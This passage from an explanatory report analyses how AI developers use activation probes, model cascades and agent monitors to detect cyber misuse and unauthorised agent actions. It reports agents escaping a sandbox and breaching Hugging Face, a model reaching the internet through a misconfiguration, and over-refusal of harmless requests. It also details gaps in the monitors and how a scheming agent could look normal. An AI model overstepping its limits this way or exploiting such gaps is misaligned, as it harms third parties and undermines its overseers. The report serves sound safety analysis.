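They therefore combined the two. The probe scored every conversation, a language model read the k% with scores closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores for those conversations. With most of the language models, the combination had a higher AUC than either part alone. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that read 40% of the conversations in this way did as well as the same model reading all of them. The exception was the strongest monitor, the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the probe to it reduced the computation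 needed but did not improve the best AUC.

Choosing cases near the median score works in this test because half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median roughly separates the two groups. In a service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, almost all the exchanges nearest the median would be plainly harmless. A live cascade needs some other rule, such as fixed score thresholds.

### Attacks and ordinary security work

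Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to read only the prompt, while Anthropic's probe also reads the reply as the model writes it. Kramár's team chose cyber misuse partly because it is hard to detect. Defenders ask about the same vulnerabilities and tools as attackers, and both kinds of request resemble requests for help with code, which are even more common.

One of the harmless test prompts asks how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit reporting company. Others ask the model to review code for vulnerabilities or come from learners on security training platforms. A student, a defender and an attacker could all type some of these questions in the same words. Security experts labeled the short prompts, but even a perfect classifier couldn't tell these users' intentions apart from the prompt alone.

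The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, only 41 of which were multi-turn attacks (conversations that start harmlessly and become malicious over several messages). None of the training prompts was very long. The test data had nine parts:

- Ordinary prompts, short and long, that have nothing to do with cyberattacks.
- Harmless questions about security, in single prompts and in multi-turn conversations.
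- Attacks in short prompts, long prompts and multi-turn conversations.
- Short attacks to which the researchers had applied publicly known jailbreaks.
- Short attacks that a language model had reworded (automated red teaming). An automated judge checked that the model's replies to these were still harmful.

The researchers made each long prompt by combining a short request with large amounts of openly licensed code. The ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit.

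### Finding a short request in a long prompt

All of these probes read one layer, about halfway through the model. They differ mainly in how they turn the activations of many tokens into one score. Let x_j be the activation at token j of a prompt with n tokens. A mean probe computes a weighted sum at each token, written w · x_j, and averages the results:

mean score = (1/n) × Σ_j (w · x_j)

The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list of numbers, y_j. An attention probe then computes two weighted sums at each token. The value v · y_j measures how harmful the token looks, and q · y_j determines how much the token counts:

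attention score = Σ_j a_j (v · y_j), where a_j = exp(q · y_j) / Σ_i exp(q · y_i)

The weights a_j add up to 1. Each pair of v and q forms a "head", and the probe adds up the scores of its heads. A MultiMax probe drops the weights and takes the highest value for each head h:

MultiMax score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

A rolling-mean probe takes the attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head and windows ending at token t, this is

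rolling score = max_t [ Σ_j a_j (v · y_j) / Σ_j a_j ], with j running from t − 9 to t

The selected probe is of this kind and has 10 heads. McKenzie and colleagues had also taken the maximum over windows, but they used plain averages.

The choice between these formulas matters mainly for long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 10 consecutive ones score 5 and the rest score −0.1. The mean is (50 − 999) / 10,000 ≈ −0.09, so a mean probe with a threshold of 0 would not flag the prompt. The highest-scoring 10-token window still has a mean of 5, however much harmless text surrounds it.

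Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the probe gives each of the 10 harmful tokens 7.4 times the weight of any other token. In a 1,000-token prompt, the weighted average is about 0.25, and the probe flags the prompt. In a 10,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.06, and the probe clears it. Training on short prompts doesn't produce weights high enough for a prompt of a million tokens.

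The measured results follow the same pattern. The table gives false positive rates for the harmless prompts and miss rates for the attacks.

| Test data | Mean probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
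| Harmless multi-turn conversations | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Miss rate** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Reworded attacks | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The mean probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, the attention probe 87.88% and the selected probe 3.03%. These percentages are consistent with 229, 203 and 7 misses out of 231 prompts. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 long attacks for testing, but they excluded most of the underlying requests because of overlap with the training data. Even with 231 prompts, the selected probe's advantage over the two simpler probes is far too large to be due to chance, but its advantage over Flash (7 misses against 14) could be due to chance.

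In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe missed most of the attacks and flagged none of the ordinary long prompts, as one would expect from dilution. They, however, describe the probe's problem on long prompts as too many false alarms.

Taking a maximum creates a different problem, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a stray high value. One MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.76% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of them. Averaging over a window, as Anthropic's probe does, reduces this risk.

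Another solution is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and had the lowest overall error of any probe, but its training cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. The rolling-mean probe came close without training on long prompts.

The researchers also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. An early program and the final one both take maximums over tokens, much as MultiMax does. The final one performed about as well as the selected probe. This search did use some long prompts to score candidates, so it is weaker evidence that a design can generalise from short prompts to long ones.

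The best probe design depends on the task. McKenzie and colleagues tested prompts of at most about 4,000 tokens and found that attention and plain averaging beat taking the maximum over windows, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Kramár and colleagues likewise found plain attention among the best designs on a set of standard classification tasks, where the test data resembled the training data.

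Google DeepMind's results may understate how well linear probes can work. The researchers tuned the training for larger probes, and their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81 on the standard tasks, compared with 0.94 in earlier work for ordinary logistic regression, another way of fitting a linear probe. In the same setup, the moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The researchers did not test Anthropic's later probe, which reads all layers, so their results don't show which company's design is better.

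### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

To compare detectors with a single number, Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions. Their published totals match

test error = (50A + 5M + 2S) / 57

where A is the average false positive rate on ordinary prompts, M the average miss rate and S the average false positive rate on harmless security questions. For Flash, A is about 0.5%, M is 11.5% and S is 16.9%, which gives 2.04%.

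In the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, one extra percentage point in A means about 10,000 more false alarms, and ten extra points in M mean 10 more missed attacks. The formula gives these equal weight, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. The low weight on S means people who work in security would get many more false alarms than everyone else.

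The selected probe has a test error of 2.64%, higher than Flash's 2.04%. It flags fewer harmless security questions than Flash, but more ordinary prompts, and it misses more attacks. Most of its misses are multi-turn attacks, of which it missed 26.25%, and reworded attacks, of which it missed 42.46%. Both rates are about twice Flash's. The small number of multi-turn attacks in the training data may explain some of these misses. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

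Flash is probably the better detector on this measure, but its lead over the probe is small enough that a somewhat different test set could have reversed the order. For language models, the researchers calculate a margin of error from the number of test prompts. Applying the same method to the sample sizes that the percentages imply gives a margin of about 0.35 points for Flash and 0.4 for the probe. The gap of 0.6 points is only slightly larger than the combined margin of about 0.5. The probe flagged about 10 of the 812 ordinary long prompts and Flash about 6, and this difference of four prompts accounts for about a third of the gap.

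Kramár and colleagues nevertheless write that one of their probes, a version of the rolling-mean probe that uses MultiMax scoring when it runs, "outperforms all LLMs". This claim still conflicts with the main results in the fourth version of the paper, where the probe has a test error of 2.50%. That is worse than both Flash (2.04%) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), and better only than the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%).

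The claim may be a leftover from an earlier draft, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With those weights, two rolling-mean probes had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, and the best language model had 0.94%. But the version named in the claim had 0.95%, so it didn't beat every language model on that measure either.

The researchers changed the weight because the old one produced thresholds that let too many attacks through. With the old threshold, the selected probe missed about 70% of the reworded attacks. The language models' answers were the same under both sets of weights because a prompted model answers yes or no, with no threshold to adjust. Whether a probe beats a language model therefore depends on how much weight one gives to missed attacks relative to false alarms. The safest conclusion is that the best probes come close to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth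 of the cost.

Even so, the selected probe would make a poor blocker on its own. A false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts would mean about 7,000 false alarms per million prompts, while Anthropic's combined system refused about 500 exchanges per million in total. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because the Gemini figure comes from a test on coding prompts and a threshold the researchers chose for a different trade-off. The gap is still a reason to use the probe as a first stage.

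### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

In the Gemini cascade, the probe alone classifies prompts that score below its lower threshold or above its upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this avoids calling the second model on obvious attacks, but Flash can't correct false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with Flash deciding every case. They then gradually hand the lowest- and highest-scoring cases to the probe, which labels the low scores harmless and the high scores harmful. Each case handed over saves a call to Flash and may add or remove an error. The two ends don't affect each other, so at each step the procedure can take cases from whichever end adds less error per call saved. The band of scores still sent to Flash need not be symmetric around the probe's ordinary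 threshold, which is useful when false alarms and misses are weighted so differently.

A cascade can make fewer errors than either of its parts. Suppose the probe makes 26 errors in 1,000 cases, 20 of them among the 80 cases where its confidence is lowest. Flash makes 20 errors in the same 1,000 cases, 8 of them among those 80. If the cascade sends those 80 cases to Flash, it makes 8 errors on those and 6 on the other 920, for a total of 14.

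In the Gemini tests, the lowest error came from deferring about 8% of cases to Flash. Deferring more increased the error, presumably because the probe had classified the extra cases better than Flash did. Deferring 8% costs roughly a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. Kramár and colleagues say that the cascade beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would require deferring fewer cases. One of their appendices gives the lowest-error share as about 3% rather than 8%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

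The share could also be quite different in a live service, because attacks and tricky security questions would be much rarer than in the tests.

Flash was a better second stage than the larger Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's extra reasoning. They tried eight other prompts for the language models and found none that reduced both false alarms and misses. Fine-tuning a second-stage model, as Anthropic did, might have improved the cascade, but they didn't do this.

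The cascade's lead over its parts is less certain than the best estimates suggest. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars of most settings overlap. The bars for probes show how much the result would change if the researchers trained another 100 copies from random starting points and kept the best one, while the bars for language models show the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. The probes' bars leave out this second source of uncertainty, so they are too narrow for judging how the probes would do on new prompts. The researchers also used the test results to choose the best point on the cascade's curve, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

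As in Anthropic's cascade, the second model, here Flash, never receives an attack that the probe marks as safe. It can therefore help catch the reworded and multi-turn attacks only when the probe's result is uncertain.

### Adding computation inside the probe

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, also spend more computation on uncertain cases, but they do so within the probe. Their classifier starts as a linear probe and adds terms that respond to combinations of activation numbers:

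score = b + w · z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_(k,r) (u_(k,r) · z)^k, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

z is the average activation over all tokens of the prompt. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. For each power k, the classifier computes 64 more weighted sums u · z, raises each one to the power k and adds the results using learned weights λ.

A made-up example shows why such terms might help. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for how much the prompt is about hacking and one for how strongly it asks for instructions. A news question about a breach gives (2, 0), a recipe request gives (0, 2) and a request for help with an attack gives (1, 1). A linear probe's score for the attack is always the average of its scores for the other two prompts, so it can't flag the attack without also flagging at least one of them. The product of the two numbers is 1 for the attack and 0 for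 the other prompts, so a probe that uses the product can flag the attack alone.

Oldfield and colleagues train the terms in order and freeze each before adding the next, so the classifier still works if it stops early. After each term, the classifier stops if the sigmoid of the running total is close enough to 0 or 1, and otherwise adds the next term. On Gemma 3 27B, stopping early often did about as well as always computing every term, and used only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

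The gains in accuracy were small. The researchers tested four models on WildGuardMix, a public dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. The full polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points, depending on the model, in F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). It also did slightly better than small neural networks of a similar size. On some categories of harmful prompt, the gain over a linear probe was up to 10%.

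Changing the data had a much larger effect. On Gemma 3 27B, the polynomial probe's F1 score fell from 98.3% on a held-out part of the training data to 88.9% on the separate test set. The linear probe's score fell by a similar amount, from 97.8% to 88.0%, so the polynomial's extra terms gave very little protection against the drop.

Stopping early also saves little computation in absolute terms. For Gemma 3 27B, all the extra terms together need about 2.8 million operations per prompt, a tiny fraction of what the model uses on a single token, so there is little reason to skip any of them. Stopping early saves much more when the next stage is a language model, as in the Gemini cascade.

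The main results in *Beyond Linear Probes* compare the polynomial probe with other probes, and the comparison with guard models is in an appendix. The main results therefore don't establish that a better probe could replace the second stage. Oldfield and colleagues see probes and guard models as complementary and suggest that a language model could run after the last polynomial term.

On long prompts, the polynomial has the same weakness as the mean probe. It averages the activations before computing any of its terms, so a short harmful passage would be diluted by then.

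## OpenAI's activation classifiers and agent monitoring

OpenAI uses activation classifiers in its public products to help stop users from getting dangerous assistance with biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. In its own research, it uses them to help detect agents that take unauthorised actions, such as leaving a test environment to break into another company's computers. The misuse system can hold back part of a reply before the user reads it. The agent monitors run alongside the agent and may detect an action only after it has happened. Almost all the published figures for both systems come from OpenAI.

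### Pausing a reply while a second check decides

In July 2026 OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models: Sol (the most capable), Terra (a cheaper version), and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers as a new safeguard for Sol and Terra. The classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If these suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the service pauses the stream to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the service blocks the reply. Otherwise the stream resumes.

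When OpenAI's activation classifier flags a reply, the reply pauses, and no more text reaches the user while a second check runs. A false alarm from the classifier therefore delays the reply instead of causing a refusal, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold than it could if the classifier blocked replies by itself.

OpenAI has not published how often streams pause or for how long. If 2% of replies paused for four seconds each, the delay would average 0.08 seconds per reply, but someone who works in a sensitive field might see a pause in most replies.

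OpenAI's activation classifier has less influence on the final decision than the probes in the other two companies' systems. Google DeepMind's probe alone determines the outcome in high-scoring cases, and Anthropic's still contributes to the final score after the second model has read the exchange. OpenAI's separate check can fully override the classifier's result. This reduces wrongful blocks, but harmful content gets through if either the classifier or the check misses it.

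OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model, and it uses the pausing system only for what it calls higher-risk use cases.

### The topical classifier and the safety reasoner

A two-tier cascade also scans every conversation with any of the three models. The first tier is a fast topical classifier that checks whether the conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. It classifies by subject rather than harm, so a student's question about how viruses spread could go on to the second tier.

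Sol and Terra have two kinds of topical classifier, one based on activation classifiers and the other an updated version of the classifier OpenAI used with earlier models. Luna has only the updated classifier. A conversation goes to the second tier if any classifier flags it. Suppose each of two classifiers catches 90% of the relevant conversations and wrongly flags 3% of the others. Together they would catch 99% of the relevant conversations if their misses were independent, but only 90% if they missed the same ones. They would wrongly flag between 3% and 6% of the others, which would mainly add computation.

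The second tier is a safety reasoner, a language model that OpenAI trained to decide which category in its list of threats a reply falls under, if any. The system blocks replies in the high-risk categories. The pausing system also sends concerning conversations to the reasoner.

OpenAI compares the reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard, one of its open-weight models, which reads a written policy and a text, then reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. Such a model can apply a revised policy without retraining, whereas Anthropic retrains its classifiers when it changes their constitution. However, the reasoning takes time and computation.

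Under the policy, the system blocks openly malicious requests and, for most users, some dual-use help (help that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes), such as large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities or troubleshooting certain virus experiments. Vetted researchers and security staff can apply for less restrictive access.

### Recall without a false positive rate

OpenAI reports the following recall for the two tiers together.

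| | Prompt | Generation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test set was deliberately difficult, combining borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of rare behaviour. Recall is probably higher on plain misuse and could be lower against people who keep adjusting their attacks. The system catches a conversation only if both tiers flag it, so each tier's recall in cybersecurity must be at least 80.6%.

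OpenAI does not define the columns, but "overall" presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the reply. On that reading, checking prompts as well as replies halves the misses in biology, from 10.3% to 5.2%, but reduces them only from 20.2% to 19.4% in cybersecurity. If misses on prompts were independent of misses on replies, the system would have missed both in only about 5% of the cyber cases. Most of the cyber cases it misses therefore seem hard to recognise from either the prompt or the reply.

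A cascade that blocked every conversation about biology would have a recall of 100%, so judging this system also requires its precision or false positive rate. The system card gives neither, so readers cannot tell how many legitimate users the system blocked to achieve this recall.

OpenAI also claims that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Better detection of the same activity could explain the whole increase only if the earlier safeguards caught at most 10% of it, because recall can't exceed 100%. Much of the increase probably came from blocking more ambiguous requests, since "potentially harmful" is a broad category and OpenAI says it chose a more conservative approach for this release. Some of those requests would have come from attackers and some from people doing ordinary security work.

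OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users. In ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, much as Anthropic's service switches flagged requests from Fable 5 to an Opus model. OpenAI does not say how many users have to retry.

### Attacks on the complete system

Outside testers provided some evidence independent of OpenAI's choice of test cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. It had information that real attackers would not have, including the safety reasoner's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

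OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The best attack it found initially succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the safeguards in place, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the system. This shows that the fix worked on that attack, but the institute's results are better evidence of how easily a skilled attacker with privileged information could find another.

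### Misuse checks for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept the pausing system and the two-tier cascade for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model it released in September. For accounts it considers higher-risk, it made the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests and gave the monitors more context.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an outside test that measured both how often harmful requests got through and how often harmless ones were refused. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent biology requests to each model with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. Astra also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

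Whether that is an improvement depends on what share of requests are harmful. If one request in 100 were harmful, about 40% of Sol's refusals would be correct, compared with only about 15% of Astra's. For a danger as severe as a biological weapon, OpenAI may reasonably accept many wrongful refusals to prevent one successful attempt, but the test shows a drawback that the recall figures leave out.

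SecureBio counted refusals by the model as well as blocks by the system, so the result can't be attributed to the activation classifiers alone. Astra's training probably accounts for part of both changes. In OpenAI's tests of the models alone, the share of safe responses to severe biology prompts rose from 94.3% for Sol to 99.8% for Astra, while unnecessary refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

### The first figures on internal coding agents

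The second use of monitoring is to check what an agent does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. An agent might bypass a restriction to finish its task. A filter for dangerous requests could miss this because the user's request may be harmless.

In March 2026 OpenAI published results from monitoring the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was an LLM judge that read the agents' reasoning and actions. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of everything an agent did on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red-teaming by OpenAI. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

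If each trajectory was one conversation, there was at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 conversations. The rate for ordinary work was lower, because red-teaming produced many of these alerts. The true rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower than the alert rate, depending on how many incidents the monitor missed and how many of its alerts were wrong.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is a useful check, because a monitor that missed obvious incidents would have failed it. But it does not measure recall, which could be much lower, because employees mostly report incidents they notice, and those are probably also easier for a monitor to catch.

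| | Conspicuous incidents | Subtle incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reported by staff | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 270 | 370 |

The monitor flags all 20 incidents that staff report and 350 that they don't. It misses the other 630 of the 1,000 incidents, so its recall is 37%. The staff reports can't reveal these misses because staff reported none of them.

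The sample is also small. Even if the 20 reports had been drawn at random from all incidents, catching all 20 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. A better test would have people review a random sample of the traffic that the monitor did not flag, or insert known incidents and count how many the monitor catches. The second method only covers kinds of misbehaviour that the testers have thought of.

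The absence of top-level alerts has the same weakness. It gives some reassurance that agents aren't scheming crudely, but an agent that schemed competently would try to look normal.

### Classifiers at every token

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking skills escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on what it considered the highest-risk work and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that their three-week outside test of the monitoring in place up to July 21 found several new vulnerabilities.

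OpenAI announced a replacement on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token the model generates. They escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation at each stage. The investigators examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

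OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluation. After deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

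This default matters because an uncertain team might otherwise let an expensive training run continue while it investigated. The drawback is that a false alarm that takes three hours to disprove would stop legitimate work for two and a half hours.

The two periods add up to an hour, which begins only when the system flags the concern. If an agent left its sandbox at noon and the system flagged the first sign at 12:20, the team could meet both targets and still not pause the agent until 1:20. An agent can do a great deal in those 80 minutes. The monitoring is therefore better suited to stopping a long attack partway through than to preventing a single destructive command.

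### What the 20% overhead covers

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute that the monitored agents use to generate text and actions, though the overhead varies a lot between workloads. Anthropic's compute figures are not comparable because they are relative to an older classifier system.

The 20% figure does not show how much monitoring adds to OpenAI's total costs, because that depends on how much of its computing the company monitors. If a quarter of all its computation were monitored inference, the overhead would be 5% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose the monitored share. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

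If the activation classifiers are similar to the probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested, they can account for very little of the 20%, and most of it must come from the investigators. OpenAI has not published the share of traffic that the classifiers escalate, so the 20% could equally mean that investigators use as much computation as the agent and read a fifth of the traffic, or that they use five times as much and read 4%.

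### The layers in OpenAI's later account

OpenAI's fuller description, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026), divides the internal system into activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that meant some false alarms. The reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, the investigative agent can read transcripts from earlier in the task, look up what an evaluation was meant to test, and write and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. Running code helps because a transcript alone may not show whether an agent has reached the open internet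 or only a simulation of it.

However, frontier reinforcement learning runs and OpenAI's internal Codex traffic bypass the probes and go directly to the reviewer. These are among the most important things to monitor, so the activation classifiers have a smaller role than the August description suggests. NDTV Profit attributes the bypass to the probes' sensitivity. Perhaps they flagged so much of this traffic that screening it saved little computation, but outsiders can't check this unless OpenAI publishes the probes' error rates.

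For this traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window. A long turn could therefore go unchecked for some time. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. With that interval and the two targets from August, a pause would come at most about 90 minutes after an action, provided that the first review recognised the problem and everyone met the targets.

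OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have passed. This addresses much of the problem with relying on staff reports, because a random sample can include incidents that nobody noticed. Suppose the probes pass 1,000,000 trajectories and the reviewer finds three real incidents in the 50,000 that it samples. The best estimate is then 3 × 20 = 60 missed incidents. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three cases, and its 95% Poisson interval is about 12 to 175.

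The estimate includes only the probes' misses that the reviewer can recognise, so it will be too low if the probes and the reviewer tend to overlook the same behaviour. Having people review a smaller random sample could help, though they also have trouble recognising subtle sabotage in a long transcript.

### Two tests of the response time

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident.

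The replay is a necessary test, since the system should at least catch the incident that prompted it. But OpenAI knew what had happened when it built the system, so the result probably overstates how well the system would detect an unfamiliar attack.

A training incident in September is better evidence, because it happened while the system was live. A model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This is well within the 30-minute target. But it is a single incident that the monitor caught, and an account like this would not include incidents it missed, so the speed of the response is little evidence of recall.

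### Monitoring Astra in customers' hands

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it began monitoring customers' use for unauthorised actions, as it already did in its own research. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools and uses significant compute. The company has not said whether the 20% estimate also applies to external use.

The external monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions, along with the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for behaviour outside the user's instructions, such as transferring sensitive data without permission or deleting something the user wanted to keep. If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), users of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the agent continues,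 while tasks stop if they run through the API (the interface for other companies' software).

OpenAI acknowledges several gaps. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent without delaying its actions, harm can occur before it intervenes, and it may miss misaligned behaviour entirely. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to its Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the Responses API, the monitor can send an alert but can't connect separate requests into one trajectory or pause the conversation. An attack spread over many such requests would be harder to recognise, since each one might look harmless.

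OpenAI also can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation, because its monitoring works within agreements not to retain some customers' data. A company whose agent was stopped halfway through a long job could therefore find it hard to tell a false alarm from a real incident.

OpenAI warns that the system may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI has not published a false positive rate for the external monitor.

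### When written reasoning becomes less informative

OpenAI's reviewers rely heavily on an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less reliable for monitoring than Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. In the same tests, a monitor that could also read the agent's actions, the kind OpenAI uses in production, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

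OpenAI names activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. The approach is attractive because a model produces activations whether or not it writes down its reasoning. But in the present system, the activation probes only determine what the reviewer reads, and the reviewer judges from text and actions. If a probe responds to something the agent never wrote down, the reviewer may find nothing wrong and dismiss the alert. To benefit fully from activation monitoring, OpenAI would need a way to investigate the activations themselves and work out what a high score indicates.

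## What a record of model internals can reveal

A probe scores activations for a property that its developers chose in advance. To explain a high score, or to find problems that nobody thought to look for, researchers need tools that describe activations in words. Anthropic used two such tools on transcripts of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found episodes in which the internals suggested a motive that was absent from the written reasoning.

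Activations can show how a model processed text, which someone reading only a log of its prompts, reasoning and answers has to guess. Strictly speaking, they add no information to a complete log, because anyone with the log and the same version of the model can recompute them. Their usefulness therefore depends on whether descriptions of them are accurate and whether a careful reader would have reached the same conclusions from the text alone.

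### Describing activations in words

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an activation a as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each pattern d is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation, and f is its strength, which is never negative. In the standard method, developers train the network to minimise

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

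where â is the sum of the patterns. The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation. The second penalises using many patterns at once, so most of the strengths end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two.

Researchers call each pattern a feature. Features have no labels after training, so researchers label each one by looking at the passages where it is strongest and the words it makes the model more likely to write. For instance, they might label a feature "deception" because it is strong on passages about con artists and forged letters, but "crime fiction" could fit the same passages.

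An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes one activation and writes a short description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic trains them. The researchers start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation. After a warm-up on summaries written by another model, training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

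variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A value of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means a perfect copy. The finished verbalizers reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions leave out a fair amount of the information in the activations.

This training does not check whether each sentence is true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizers invent details at a substantial rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that was not in the text. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could only check claims about the input text, and there is no comparable way to check a claim about the model's motive.

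### Searching training transcripts for strong features

Anthropic applied both tools to Mythos Preview and published the results in the model's system card in April 2026. In one project, researchers searched transcripts from reinforcement learning. They first used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They then sampled transcripts at intervals during training, recorded each feature's highest strength in each transcript, and flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a comparison set.

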